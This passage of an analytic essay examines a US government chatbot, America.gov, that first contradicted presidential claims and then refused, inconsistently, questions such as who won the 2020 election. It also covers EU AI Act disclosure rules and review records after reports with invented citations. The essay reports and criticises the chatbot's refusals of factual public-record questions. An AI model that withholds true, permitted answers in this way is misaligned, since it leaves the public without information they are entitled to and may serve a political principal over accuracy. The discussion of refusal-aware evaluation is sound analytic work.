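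The chatbot soon contradicted several of the president's claims. When the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election, the chatbot answered that official sources did not show fraud widespread enough to change the outcome. It also attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions and, when asked about a third term, cited the constitutional limit of two (Weissert, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, 2026). CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale found that it also disputed Trump's claims about grocery prices and $21 trillion of investment, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026).

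While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began to decline some of these questions as political. It also declined to tell the Associated Press whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. The next day's results were inconsistent:

| Who asked on 30 September | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An Axios reporter, about 9:15 am | 2020 election | Refused |
| Her colleague in Arkansas | 2020 election | Answered that Joe Biden won |
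| Dale | 2020 election and inflation | Refused both |
| Agence France-Presse | 2020 election | Refused |
| Agence France-Presse | Inflation under Biden | Answered, contradicting Trump |
| The Axios reporter, later that day | 2020 election | Answered that Biden won |

*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports the Axios results. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports those of the news agency Agence France-Presse. The reporters did not all use the same wording, which may explain some of the differences.

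The White House said America.gov "will continue to be updated" to provide accurate and reliable federal information. The statement neither confirms nor denies that anyone changed the chatbot to stop it from contradicting the president. The General Services Administration did not immediately answer Axios's questions about the chatbot's guardrails.

These reports do not establish the cause. Fortune headlined the Associated Press story with the claim that the White House had made the chatbot stop answering, and Raw Story used the word "reprogrammed" in its headline, but neither article gives enough evidence to support its headline. Dale wrote only that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot.

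David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Axios several innocent explanations. A question about an election may be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so chance decides whether it answers. Gemini and Grok may also treat the question differently. America.gov may store some answers for up to two hours, so many users could have received the same refusal. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads a foundation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance might be responsible, but said the guardrails could also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

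The timing of the first refusals makes a deliberate change plausible. The answers returned the next day, which suggests that any such change was temporary or incomplete, but fits the innocent explanations just as well. The operator could probably settle whether the change was deliberate by publishing the dated versions of the chatbot's instructions and the log of which model gave each answer. The chatbot's own statements about its instructions would be poor evidence, because a model can be wrong about how it works.

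### Whether an answer is true and whether the institution approves it

Whether an official answer is true is a separate question from whether the institution is willing to publish it under its name. South Africa's draft policy received Cabinet approval even though some of its sources did not exist. America.gov's first answer about the 2020 election was true, but it contradicted the head of the government that published it.

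A government's approval can sometimes determine the correct answer. If a minister has the power to set the heating grant at £250 and does so, £250 becomes the correct answer. But no minister can change who won a past election or what the inflation rate was in a given year. For questions like these, an approval step can make an answer more acceptable to the institution without making it more accurate.

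A government can still legitimately require approval of its chatbot's answers. It has good reason to stop the chatbot from endorsing a party, and GOV.UK Chat's guardrails block political rhetoric. But the winner of an election is a matter of public record, and the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, quoted by The Straits Times, found that America.gov's early answers were generally based on government records. Preventing hallucinations does not justify refusing to say who won an election if the original answer was correct.

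An accuracy test could also miss the problem. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 90 of them correctly, and then stops answering 10 that it used to get right. It now gets 80 of 90 right, so its measured accuracy falls only from 90% to about 89%. If it had previously gotten some of those 10 wrong, its accuracy might not have changed at all. Evaluators therefore need to record which questions a chatbot refuses, as well as how many.

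One test for political bias is to ask a chatbot repeatedly, in the same words, who won the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. A rule against discussing elections should make it refuse all three questions. If it refused only the question about 2020, that would be evidence of selective treatment, though not of who caused it.

Errors could soon have more serious consequences. From 2027, people should be able to use America.gov to apply for services such as Medicare, the health insurance programme mainly for older people. A wrong answer about eligibility could then lead to a mistaken application, and judging by the ruling in the welder's case, the applicant might bear the loss.

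### When EU law requires disclosure

The European Union's AI Act deals with AI-written public information mainly through disclosure. Under Article 50(4), an organisation that uses AI to generate or manipulate text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" must disclose that it did so. The requirement covers public authorities as well as companies, and has applied since 2 August 2026. The postponement of the Act's rules on high-risk systems did not change that date.

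The duty to disclose the use of AI does not apply to text that has been through human review or editorial control, provided that a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A ministry that published a chatbot's output unread would have to disclose the use of AI even if it accepted responsibility for the text. Uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt.

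The Article does not require the reviewer to open the sources or catch a minimum share of errors. If the rule had covered the Deloitte report, Deloitte could have claimed the exception because someone had reviewed the AI output and the firm had taken responsibility for the report. Completing footnotes also might not count as generating or manipulating text. The report might therefore have carried no notice of AI use, even though the review had missed references to invented books.

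The exception still has a sensible purpose. Readers would soon learn very little from a label on every document that AI had helped to edit, and they can hold an identifiable publisher responsible. But the exception also encourages weak reviews, because an organisation can avoid an embarrassing label by having someone skim the text. Regulators could reduce this incentive by asking for evidence of what the reviewer did.

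Disclosure might have prompted readers to check the references sooner, but they would still have had to find the false ones themselves. Article 50(4) is therefore better understood as a rule about transparency and responsibility than as a check on accuracy.

### What a signature or review record proves

A genuine signature shows that a particular person approved a particular version of a document. It can help establish who is accountable for an error, but not whether that person read the sources. Even a written account of a review may reveal little about whether the review was adequate, as the Australian correspondence shows. In September 2025 Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the AI output in line with their training and the firm's policies, and had simply missed some errors. In an apology the next month, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes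 were not followed".

These accounts can be partly reconciled if somebody carried out a review but did it badly. A record stating only "reviewed" would not have shown how good the review was, or whether the reviewer had opened the sources or only read carefully for grammar.

After the errors were discovered, DEWR asked Deloitte to check every reference and to give a "personal assurance" that the firm would verify the final report before delivering it. A personal assurance gives a named person a strong reason to be careful, but the request to check every reference was more useful because the department could test the result by looking up references itself.

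A good review record would let another person repeat the work. For each important claim, it could give the source, the supporting passage, who read it and when. It would also list the errors found and the claims nobody checked. Such a record could still be false, but unlike a signature on the last page, it would let an auditor pick ten entries at random and compare them with the sources.

The record should also identify who was responsible for each kind of check. A drafter may rely on the quality assurance team to find false references, while that team relies on the drafter to have used real ones. A minister or client then approves the document, believing both have done their work. Adding another approval will not solve this problem if no one has been assigned to open the sources.

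Deloitte repaid part of its fee and Malatsi withdrew his policy, which gives other organisations a reason to check their references. But both steps depended on outsiders who found the errors and had a way to make them public. Publishers should also take responsibility for a text after publication by giving readers a place to report errors, keeping a public list of corrections, and showing what changed between versions.
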